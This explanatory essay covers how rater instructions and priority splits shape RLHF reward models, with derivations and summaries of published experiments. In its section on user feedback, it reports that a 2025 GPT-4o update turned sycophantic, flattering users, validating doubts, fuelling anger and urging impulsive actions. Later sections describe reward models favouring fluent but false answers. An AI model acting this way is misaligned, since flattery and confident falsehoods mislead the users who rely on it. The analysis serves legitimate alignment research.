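Hugging Face also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judge the same four chatbots under a broader instruction to compare helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. GPT-4 ranked them in the same order as the human raters had. Its scores for individual pairs matched the human scores less well, with correlations of 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.40 for summarisation and 0.33 for writing code. GPT-4 also tended to favour whichever response came first, so the instructions don't explain all the differences. Two sets of judgments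 can disagree on many pairs and still produce the same ranking, so a matching ranking is poor evidence that two evaluations applied the same priority.

### User feedback in place of instructions

Training and evaluation can also differ even when raters have no instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and found that the update had made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

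OpenAI gives its account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether responses are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also suspected changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

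People who press a thumbs-up button judge responses by their own criteria. They receive no written training priority, such as ranking truth above comfort or considering how a response will affect them later. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

The checks before release gave conflicting results. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers work from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

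The user trial failed as a check because it was too similar to the training signal. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between responses and patterns of use, so a model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well. The testers, who applied a different standard from the one the new signal rewarded, came closest to spotting the problem. Agreement between training and evaluation is therefore no safeguard when both rely on the same flawed measure, and a mismatch can be a useful warning if the developer acts on it.

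OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. In evaluation, this puts the company's own standard of behaviour above users' immediate approval. The process changes it listed cover testing, release decisions and communication, but not a new weighting of the reward signals used in training.

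## What a reward model can learn from labels made under one priority

A label records which response the rater chose but not the priority behind the choice. The reward model still ends up with some balance between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, because it has to give every response a single score. A simple model of the rater shows which labels determine that balance and how much it can differ from the balance evaluators apply.

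### Which pairs depend on the weights

Suppose a rater marks each response for helpfulness (h), truthfulness (t) and harmlessness (s), multiplies each mark by a positive weight and adds up the results:

$$u = w_h h + w_t t + w_s s$$

The rater picks the response with the higher total. This is a simplification to allow calculation, since InstructGPT's raters weighed the values by judgment. In this model, a priority is a set of weights. Putting helpfulness first makes w_h large compared with the other two weights, and putting truthfulness and harmlessness first makes those two large compared with w_h.

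Many pairs have the same winner whatever the weights are. In the tea example, the corrected advertisement is more helpful, more truthful and less harmful than the unfinished response, so every rater picks it. The label helps teach a reward model what a good advertisement looks like, but it doesn't reveal the rater's priority.

The weights matter only in a trade-off pair, where each response is better on at least one value. Suppose the compliant advertisement is 1 point more helpful than the corrected one and 4 points less truthful, and the two are equally harmless. The rater picks the compliant advertisement if w_h is more than four times w_t and the corrected one if it is less, so each label bounds the ratio of the weights. Labels on pairs with different trade-offs narrow the range of possible ratios. A false cure could also cause harm, so a real label on this pair would bound a combination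 of w_t and w_s. Separating those two weights requires pairs that differ in truthfulness or harmlessness but not both.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports two trade-offs, scored by separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one, a user asks for a senator's home address. A response that supplies an address scores 10.09 higher on helpfulness than a refusal and 45.38 lower on harmlessness. In the other, a user wants to make a phishing website more sophisticated, and a safe alternative scores 16.87 higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal and 6.19 lower on harmlessness. Under the weighted sum, a rater who prefers the refusal to the address, and the safe alternative to the bare refusal, must give harmlessness between 0.22 and 2.7 times the weight of helpfulness. The range holds only in the units of those reward models,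 but it shows that two labels can rule out many priorities.

The same paper separates genuine trade-offs like these from uninformative ones, where two responses of the same kind happen to differ slightly in opposite directions. It points out that filtering out all conflicting pairs discards both. A developer who cleaned a dataset this way would remove the only labels that depend on the priority. The remaining labels would fit either ranking of the values, so the reward model's behaviour on trade-offs would depend on how it happened to generalise.

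Only some trade-off pairs are conflict pairs. Suppose raters weigh helpfulness twice as heavily as truthfulness in training, and truthfulness twice as heavily as helpfulness in evaluation. If one response is g points more helpful and l points less truthful than the other, raters prefer it in training when g is more than half of l, and in evaluation when g is more than twice l. They therefore choose different responses only when g is between half of l and twice l. Outside that range, one response's advantage is large enough that raters choose it under both priorities.

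Pairs without a trade-off can also carry information about the weights, because the Bradley–Terry model infers weights from how consistently raters pick the better response. If raters pick a response that is 1 point more helpful 88% of the time, and one that is 1 point more truthful 73% of the time, the model implies a weight of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for truthfulness. But this works only if raters are less consistent about a value because it matters less to them. Truthfulness is often harder to check than helpfulness, so raters may be less consistent about it even if they care about it more.

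### Accuracy against the other priority

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as a "ground truth" reward, the unknown standard behind the labels. A project with a priority split has two such standards, so the same reward model has a separate accuracy for each.

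A short derivation connects them. Let a be the accuracy on labels made under the training priority, and c the conflict share. On the pairs where the priorities agree, a fraction 1 − c of the total, the reward model matches the evaluation priority with probability a. On conflict pairs the correct answer is reversed, so it matches with probability 1 − a. Accuracy against the evaluation priority is therefore

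$$(1-c)\,a + c\,(1-a) = a - c\,(2a-1)$$

If a = 0.72, about the accuracy that InstructGPT's reward models reached on their raters' labels, and c = 0.07, then accuracy against the evaluation priority is about 0.69. The value of c is only illustrative, because nobody measured the conflict share; the figure is the share of sensitive prompts among those that contractors tagged. The three-point drop would be easy to overlook or attribute to noise. On the conflict pairs alone, however, accuracy is 0.28, far worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

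A better reward model widens this gap. If a rises to 0.90, overall accuracy against the evaluation priority rises to 0.84, but accuracy on conflict pairs falls to 0.10. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the decline on conflict pairs.

The formula assumes that the reward model is equally accurate on all pairs. If it isn't, the term in brackets must use a_c, the accuracy on conflict pairs, and the formula becomes a − c(2a_c − 1). If conflict pairs are close calls that the reward model gets right only 55% of the time, judged by the training labels, the result is 0.71 overall and 0.45 on conflict pairs. If they are obvious, as with a threatening letter that does exactly what the customer asked, a_c might be 0.90, which gives 0.66 overall and 0.10 on conflict pairs. The formula still holds when raters make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are equally common under both priorities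 and unrelated to the reward model's own errors.

The conflict share matters much more, and 0.07 could be much too low for some kinds of prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness on responses from a model not yet optimised for either value. The two reward models ranked only 26% of pairs the same way, both on prompts from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and on prompts from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Random errors would pull agreement towards 50%, so they cannot explain the result.

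| Conflict share | Accuracy against the training priority | Accuracy against the evaluation priority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The last row is an extreme case because it counts all the disagreement between those two reward models as conflict. Each model scores responses on one value alone, whereas a rater with a ranked list of values still uses the lower ones when the top one doesn't settle the choice. Both datasets also contain many prompts that invite harm, whereas InstructGPT's prompts were mostly everyday requests. Still, a conflict share that is small across a whole dataset can be large among the prompts where safety is at stake.

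### What optimisation does on a conflict prompt

The policy does not respond to average accuracy. For any one prompt, it learns from the scores of the responses to that prompt. With the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, the policy that would maximise the training objective has a well-known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The odds of one response against another equal their odds in the earlier model multiplied by e^(score gap/β).

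In the tea example, the compliant advertisement scores about 1.1 points higher than the corrected one if three raters in four prefer it. Suppose the earlier model wrote the two kinds equally often. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the compliant one with odds of 3 to 1, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.2, the odds are 3 to the fifth power, or 243 to 1, so the policy writes it 99.6% of the time even though only three raters in four prefer it.

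The formula's result doesn't depend on how rare such prompts are. Requests for false advertising may have little effect on the average over all pairs, but a customer who makes one almost always gets the response that the evaluation priority ranks lower. The formula describes an ideal, though. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from other requests can also affect how it handles this one, and training may stop well before the optimum.

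Optimisation can also make the conflict harder to find. Two advertisements sampled from the earlier model form a compliant–corrected pair half the time. Two sampled from the optimised policy form one less than 1% of the time, because nearly all its advertisements make the false claim. A conflict share measured on the policy's own responses would therefore fall towards zero as the policy's behaviour got worse by the evaluation priority. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a standard test set can mislead, because during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. When the two priorities differ, measuring on the policy's own responses can mislead too, so a developer looking for the conflict has to supply the corrected advertisements that the policy now rarely writes.

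Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, training is slow however well the model ranks them. Their lower bound on training time scales with the average variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. The proof assumes that each policy update uses the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates it from samples. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the conclusion.

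Two reward models can be equally accurate against the evaluation priority and still train very different policies. The policy can shift quickly to the compliant advertisement if the reward model scores it far above the corrected one, but it stays near its starting point for a long time if the two scores are almost equal. The gap is widest where raters agree most firmly under the training priority, so the policy may well change fastest on the conflict prompts with the most obvious winners.

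*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, a public test set, with the regret of the resulting policies, meaning how far each fell short of what it could have achieved. Accuracy and regret were related, but regret varied considerably among policies whose reward models had similar accuracy. The relationship was weaker for PPO than for best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the reward model picks the best of several finished responses. None of these experiments involved a change of priority, so they show only that accuracy is an incomplete guide to how well the resulting policy performs.

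### Can a single score follow a strict ranking of values?

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can always make up for some harm. An instruction to put harmlessness first might instead mean that no gain in helpfulness makes up for even a small loss of harmlessness. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

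For values that vary continuously, no single score can represent such a preference. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, trace the result to a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes, proves it in a few lines. Applied to responses, the proof runs as follows:

1. Let harmlessness be any real number, and let helpfulness be either low or high. Suppose that a score exists which always follows the strict ranking.
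2. At each level of harmlessness, the highly helpful response must score above the less helpful one. This marks out an interval on the number line between the two scores.
3. A response at a higher level of harmlessness must score above both, even if it is less helpful. The intervals for different levels therefore never overlap.
4. Every interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But mathematicians can put all fractions into a numbered list, and they have proved that no such list can include all the real numbers. The supposed score cannot exist.

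In practice, a reward model can represent a strict priority order with a single score. Shi and colleagues prove that such a score exists if every value except possibly the lowest-ranked has countably many levels, meaning that they could be put in a numbered list. Rating scales meet this condition. If raters mark each value from 1 to 7, the score can use the marks as digits, with harmlessness as the hundreds, truthfulness as the tens and helpfulness as the units. A response with marks of 7, 1 and 1 then scores 711 and beats one with 6, 7 and 7, which scores 677. The set of possible texts is also countable, and finite if they have a maximum length, so every consistent ranking of actual responses has a score that represents it.

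But a very strict ranking is still awkward to train on. Suppose harmlessness varies in steps of 0.01 and helpfulness runs from 1 to 7. For the smallest step in harmlessness to outweigh the largest possible gain in helpfulness, harmlessness must have more than 600 times the weight of helpfulness. Developers commonly rescale a reward model's scores to a standard range, which would leave only tiny differences between equally harmless responses. According to Razin and colleagues, the training signal from a prompt fades as the variance of its responses' scores shrinks. The policy would then learn to be helpful very slowly on ordinary requests, where it is unlikely to write anything harmful.

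Under a strict helpfulness-first rule, the rater almost never gets as far as truthfulness or harmlessness, because two responses are almost never exactly equally helpful on a fine enough scale. A score for helpfulness alone would therefore represent the rule nearly perfectly. InstructGPT's training raters were told to consider all three values, so they presumably treated small differences in helpfulness as ties. The evaluation rule also allows for small differences, and a rule that does this can be impossible to represent with any score.

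### How the evaluation rule can go in circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analysed a rule of this type, the lexicographic semiorder. As Manzini and Mariotti (2012) define it in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, the first criterion on which two options differ by more than a fixed threshold determines the choice. Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Each choice is sensible, but with three applicants, each slightly brighter and less experienced than the one before, the employer may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

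InstructGPT's evaluation rule resembles a lexicographic semiorder, since it puts truthfulness and harmlessness first but lets a much more helpful response win if it is only slightly worse on them and the stakes are low. It has an extra threshold, because the gain in helpfulness must itself be large. That does not prevent circles, as an invented case shows. Let "slightly" mean a difference of at most 1 point and "much more" a difference of at least 2. A user asks for a comic speech for a friend's birthday, and a model writes three, all free of false claims:

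| Speech | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle and dull | 2 | 0 |
| Teasing and fairly funny | 1 | 2 |
| Savage and very funny | 0 | 4 |

A rater who follows the rule exactly makes these choices:

- The teasing speech beats the gentle one, because it is much more helpful and only slightly less harmless.
- The savage speech beats the teasing one for the same reason.
- The gentle speech beats the savage one, because a difference of 2 points in harmlessness is more than slight.

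No set of scores agrees with all three choices. The savage speech would have to score above the teasing one, the teasing one above the gentle one, and the gentle one above the savage one, which would put the savage speech above itself. Tversky notes that scores can represent preferences only if the preferences are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. For a finite or countable set of options, transitivity is also sufficient. This problem therefore remains when the marks are whole numbers or the responses are few, whereas the one in Debreu's result goes away.

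Changing the threshold would not remove the circle either. If "much more" meant 3 points, speeches with helpfulness marks of 0, 3 and 6 would form the same circle. It arises whenever two slight differences add up to more than a slight one and the scales are long enough to fit both. In high-stakes domains the rule makes no exception for helpfulness, so this kind of circle cannot occur there.

A developer who wanted to remove the priority split might use the evaluation rule for training labels too. In the speech example, the result would depend on which pairs the raters labelled. If they labelled all three pairs equally often, the loss would be smallest when every speech had the same score, so the reward model would learn no preference among them. If they labelled only the two pairs of neighbouring speeches, the reward model would learn to score the savage speech highest, even though raters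 applying the rule would choose the gentle speech over the savage one.

Having raters rank whole lists of responses, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hides the problem, because pairs taken from a ranked list can never form a cycle. A rater who ranks the three speeches has to break the rule on at least one pair, perhaps without noticing, and the data doesn't show which pair. The rater could instead declare a tie, but the paper dropped ties.

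Suppose that each rater gives up one of the three choices at random. Each pair then follows the rule in two lists out of three, and two raters agree on a given pair 56% of the time. Anyone who saw only the labels would think the raters simply had different tastes. More raters or better supervision would not reduce the disagreement, because the rule causes it.

Whether real raters make circular choices is less certain. Tversky asked students to choose repeatedly between simple gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of circular choices. Six of the eight made such choices over five weekly sessions, although the result was statistically significant for only five students. The students were almost certain that their preferences were consistent. But *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines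 his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. Raters may well adjust the rule as they apply it, so that their choices are consistent. Their labels would then teach a reward model an unwritten priority that is close to the written one but not identical.

### Labels from both priorities in one pool

So far each reward model has learned from labels made under a single priority. Developers sometimes add comparisons from model tests to the training data, as the WebGPT and Anthropic researchers both did. If the instructions for those tests had differed from the instructions for labelling, the training data would have mixed labels made under two priorities, with nothing to mark which priority each label followed.

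In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the raters' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity and the objective behind a label. They prove that a reward model trained on such a pool with the usual loss ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the other available responses. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

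An invented example shows how this affects a priority split. The landlord again wants to scare a tenant into leaving, and the model offers three responses: a polished version of the threatening letter, the polite letter and a refusal. Raters who put helpfulness first supply 60% of the labels and prefer the responses in that order. The other 40% come from raters who put truthfulness and harmlessness first and prefer the polite letter, then the refusal, then the threatening letter.

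The threatening letter beats each of the other responses in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 60%. The polite letter beats the threat 40% of the time and the refusal every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores the polite letter highest, even though most labels comparing the two letters favour the threat. The threat would score highest only if helpfulness-first labels made up more than two thirds of the pool.

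Suppose the model also writes a rough version of the threatening letter. Raters who prioritize helpfulness rank it second because it at least does what the landlord asked, while the other raters rank it last.

| Response | Rank, helpfulness first (60% of labels) | Rank, truthfulness and harmlessness first (40%) | Average win rate without the rough threat | Average win rate with the rough threat |
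|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished threat | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Rough threat | 2 | 4 | – | 0.40 |
| Polite letter | 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The polished threat now has the highest score, although no rater has changed their mind about it or the polite letter and the mixture of labels is the same. The extra response raised the threat's average because every rater ranks the threat above the extra response, while most rank the polite letter below it. So a reward model's balance between two pooled priorities depends partly on what else the language model wrote, and a developer can't set that balance just by choosing how many labels of each kind to collect.

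Borda counts also don't measure how much is at stake in a choice. Suppose that 60% of labels come from a priority that favours the threat by 1 point and 40% from one that favours the polite letter by 10 points. Averaged over the labels, the polite letter is 3.4 points better. If the strengths are reversed, the threat is 5.6 points better. The labels are identical in both cases because each records only a winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from unmarked comparisons can always recover the average value of each response, even with unlimited data. A developer therefore has no guarantee that a mixed pool will average out the two priorities. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels do not consistently match those trained for one value.

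Pooling is safer when raters differ at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value if the noise from hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, as when raters are sometimes distracted. A priority split breaks this condition because it greatly raises or lowers the ratings of particular responses, such as the threatening letter, and leaves most others unchanged.

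A reward model may also be able to partly infer the priority behind a label from the prompt, because Anthropic's raters wrote different kinds of prompts for the two values. InstructGPT's training and evaluation prompts came from the same kind of source, so a reward model trained on both sets of labels combined would have had little basis for telling them apart.

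## Experiments on how labelling instructions change the trained model

The calculations so far assume that changing the instructions changes raters' choices, and that this change carries over to the trained model. In the cleanest test of both assumptions, *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) had people label the same images and comments under two different instructions, then trained a model on each set of labels. The test did not involve chatbots or reward models.

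### One rule, two questions

The researchers made up four simple rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule they chose 2,000 images or comments, and 20 participants labelled every item under each instruction:

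- **Descriptive.** Participants never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a violation if a participant had marked any feature.
- **Normative.** Participants read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

In all four settings, participants who judged rule violations directly found fewer than the feature labels implied. The two procedures should give the same result, because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The labels differed significantly for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, and for 63% of the meals that people disagreed about most.

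Some of the gap could come from mistakes accumulating across features. Suppose one participant in ten mistakenly marks each absent feature, and the mistakes are independent. Then 27% of participants will mark at least one of the three, and the descriptive procedure counts each of them as finding a violation. But participants in the normative group also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which this accumulation can't explain.

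Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, but still didn't show them the rule. This group's labels also differed significantly from the normative ones. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether the question was about compliance or violation, or whether participants judged the features before or after their verdict.

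Balagopalan told MIT News that the team had not explicitly tested why the labels differ. In the paper, the researchers suggest that participants gave close cases the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because they worried that wrongly reporting one could harm the dog's owner, whereas wrongly describing a dog as large would not.

The researchers trained standard image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the normative labels as the correct answers. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about the same as from adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, using normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%, although results in that setting were noisy.

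These classifiers judged single items, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. The experiment also didn't test different priorities, because the same rule determined a violation in both conditions. This makes the result more worrying for rating projects, since labels can shift even when the ranking of values stays the same. A developer might ask raters for separate marks in one job (does the response contain a false claim? could it hurt someone?) and for an overall verdict in the other. If raters behave like these participants, they will be stricter about faults when they mark them separately, although pictures of dogs and meals are quite different from chatbot responses.

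### Reward models trained for one value

The closest equivalent with reward models is in the April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, who had collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately. They trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of the two, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons. They then tested each model on held-out labels of both kinds.

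Reward models trained on one kind of label did "significantly worse than chance" on the other, which means they usually picked the response the raters had rejected.

The instructions may not be the cause of this, because the two tasks also used different prompts. One group of raters asked for ordinary help, and the other tried to provoke bad behaviour. A single rater with one sensible priority could have produced both sets of labels by choosing the full answer to a question about cooking and the refusal of a request to help plan a robbery. A reward model trained only on the cooking questions would learn to prefer full answers, and would then score the robbery plan above the refusal. The same instructions can therefore train opposite preferences when raters apply them to different kinds of request.

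Another experiment in the same paper tested how well a detector could tell the two kinds of request apart. The detector measured how unusual a prompt was compared with helpfulness prompts, and it was not shown any harmful ones. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rate the harmlessness prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples to learn from, this rose to 94%.

The researchers suggest that reward models trained on a mixture may do something similar, first identifying the kind of conversation and then scoring the response accordingly. Larger models handled both kinds better. When the researchers weighted each harmlessness label ten times as heavily in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. With a priority split, though, the same prompt can appear with both kinds of label, so a larger reward model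 might not help.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a similar test on the public release of Anthropic's labels, to see what happens when a reward model doesn't know which value a label was about. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and one on both together. On held-out helpfulness labels, the accuracies were:

| Training labels | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% |
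| Harmlessness only | 49.5% |
| Both | 68.2% |

Combining the labels lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the combined reward model gave the harmful response the higher score less often than the helpfulness-only model did, but more often than the harmlessness-only model did.

The harmlessness-only model did about as well as guessing on helpfulness, while the ones Bai and colleagues trained did clearly worse than guessing. The two teams used different language models, which may explain the difference. The direction of the conflict is the same in both papers, but its size evidently depends on more than the instructions.

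### Detecting mixed labels without a record

If a dataset mixes labels made under different instructions, it would be useful to discover this from the labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method called distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The predicted probability that response A beats response B is

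$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the compliant tea advertisement has a mean score 1 point above the corrected one. The model predicts that the compliant advertisement wins 92% of comparisons if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. A wide range of scores lets the model represent a response that does very well by one standard and badly by another.

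To measure this over a whole dataset, the researchers divided the variance of the mean scores by the total variance, which also includes the average variance within the ranges. The result, r², is close to 1 when the responses' text accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, and falls when something outside the text, such as the instruction, matters more. They calculated r² for the version above and for a "categorical" version that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

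| Training labels | r², mean and standard deviation | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined labels, although the model was given no indication that they followed two different objectives. But r² is hard to interpret without a comparison, since 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. To know what counts as low, a developer needs results from labels known to follow one instruction, and a developer who has those probably already has good records.

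Differences in raters' tastes could lower r² just as a change of instructions could, so a low value also doesn't identify what is missing. Recovering the priority would require finding a rule that predicts the labels, but without enough trade-off pairs, many rules will predict them equally well. A rule that fits could also describe something raters did without being told to, such as favouring longer responses.

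### A cautious answer about a pumpkin

The InstructGPT researchers suspected that telling raters to reward "epistemic humility" had made their model hedge too much. In their example, a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers note that the pumpkin would probably explode, but InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately because it depended on too many factors, such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. It then listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

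Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have counted how often raters chose the more cautious of two responses, or trained a second reward model on labels made without the instruction. Without such tests, other causes remain possible. Raters may like a careful tone even when nobody tells them to reward it, or the model may have learned caution from the example responses that raters wrote, which it was trained to imitate before any comparisons were made.

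Another of the researchers' examples complicates the explanation. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT said that there was no clear answer, then described what "some experts" believe about the benefits of eating socks, and finally noted the lack of hard scientific evidence. The researchers blame a shortage of training prompts with false premises. But the response also uses humble wording while citing invented experts. If the instruction did affect the model, the model may have learned mainly a cautious style, since cautious phrasing is easier to learn than the judgment of when to be cautious.

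### When labels depart from the instructions

An instruction can affect the trained model only if raters act on it. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. As the researchers expected, the raters did little fact-checking. They often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, which the researchers describe as probably one of the simplest lies to expose.

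The reward models had a similar weakness. They reached 86% accuracy on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the three cases where they were confidently wrong, they scored a thorough but misleading response above an admission of ignorance. In the worst of these, they scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors above an admission of not knowing how the elections work. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, because people had written both responses and the reward models were trained only on text by language models.

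However, the finished larger models did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the researchers presume that the instruction about honesty contributed. Perhaps it worked where raters could recognise a falsehood without looking anything up. If so, an evaluation that puts truthfulness first will reverse fewer labels than its wording implies, because a rater who doesn't notice a false claim has no reason to change their choice.

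Results also depend on who does the rating. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with their raters' on about 320 pairs and found only 63% agreement. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, possibly because it had averaged out individual raters' mistakes. The InstructGPT researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, a difference of about three points even though all the raters had the same instructions.

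### The same person on another day

A rater may even contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF don't reflect genuine preferences. They re-examined two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

Some people in PRISM had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and found an average difference of 35. One person scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

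Constructed preferences can look much like a priority split. One person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind at the time. If they are right, the rater applied a different standard each time, even though the instructions hadn't changed. Classifying this as a constructed preference is the researchers' interpretation, though, and they can't see what the rater was thinking.

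The 44 cases don't show how common such reversals are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PluriHarms gives a better idea, because it included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, one person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The rate ranged from 5% for one pair to 24% for the pair about tampering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

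Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the effect of leaving out the less consistent raters. For each person, they divided the spread of the person's ratings on a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, by the spread expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They treated a larger ratio as less consistent. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

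An appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The figure also doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because with panels this small, drawing from a random half of the raters would flip some close decisions too. The measure also counts a wide spread of ratings within a topic as inconsistency, so a careful rater who distinguishes a topic's mild prompts from its severe ones could look less consistent than one who calls them all harmful. This might also explain part of the 13-point difference.

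Even so, the result shows that labels can change substantially while the instructions stay the same. The less consistent raters leaned towards leniency, so their errors wouldn't cancel out over many raters as random noise mostly would. Screening applicants for consistency would be difficult, because raters' demographic and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in it. The researchers didn't train reward models on the filtered labels, and they leave open whether filtering would improve the models.

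Repeated ratings would not reveal some departures from the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently for months, and the labels will then reflect three different interpretations of the developer's instruction.

### Two reward models from the same pairs

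None of these researchers trained two reward models on the same pairs of responses labelled under opposite priorities. Balagopalan and colleagues kept the items the same, but they trained classifiers and changed the kind of question instead of the ranking of values. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on conflicting labels, as did Siththaranjan and colleagues, but the conflicting labels came from different conversations. The best-known work on the subject doesn't include the comparison, though a developer may have run it privately or a published example may exist elsewhere.

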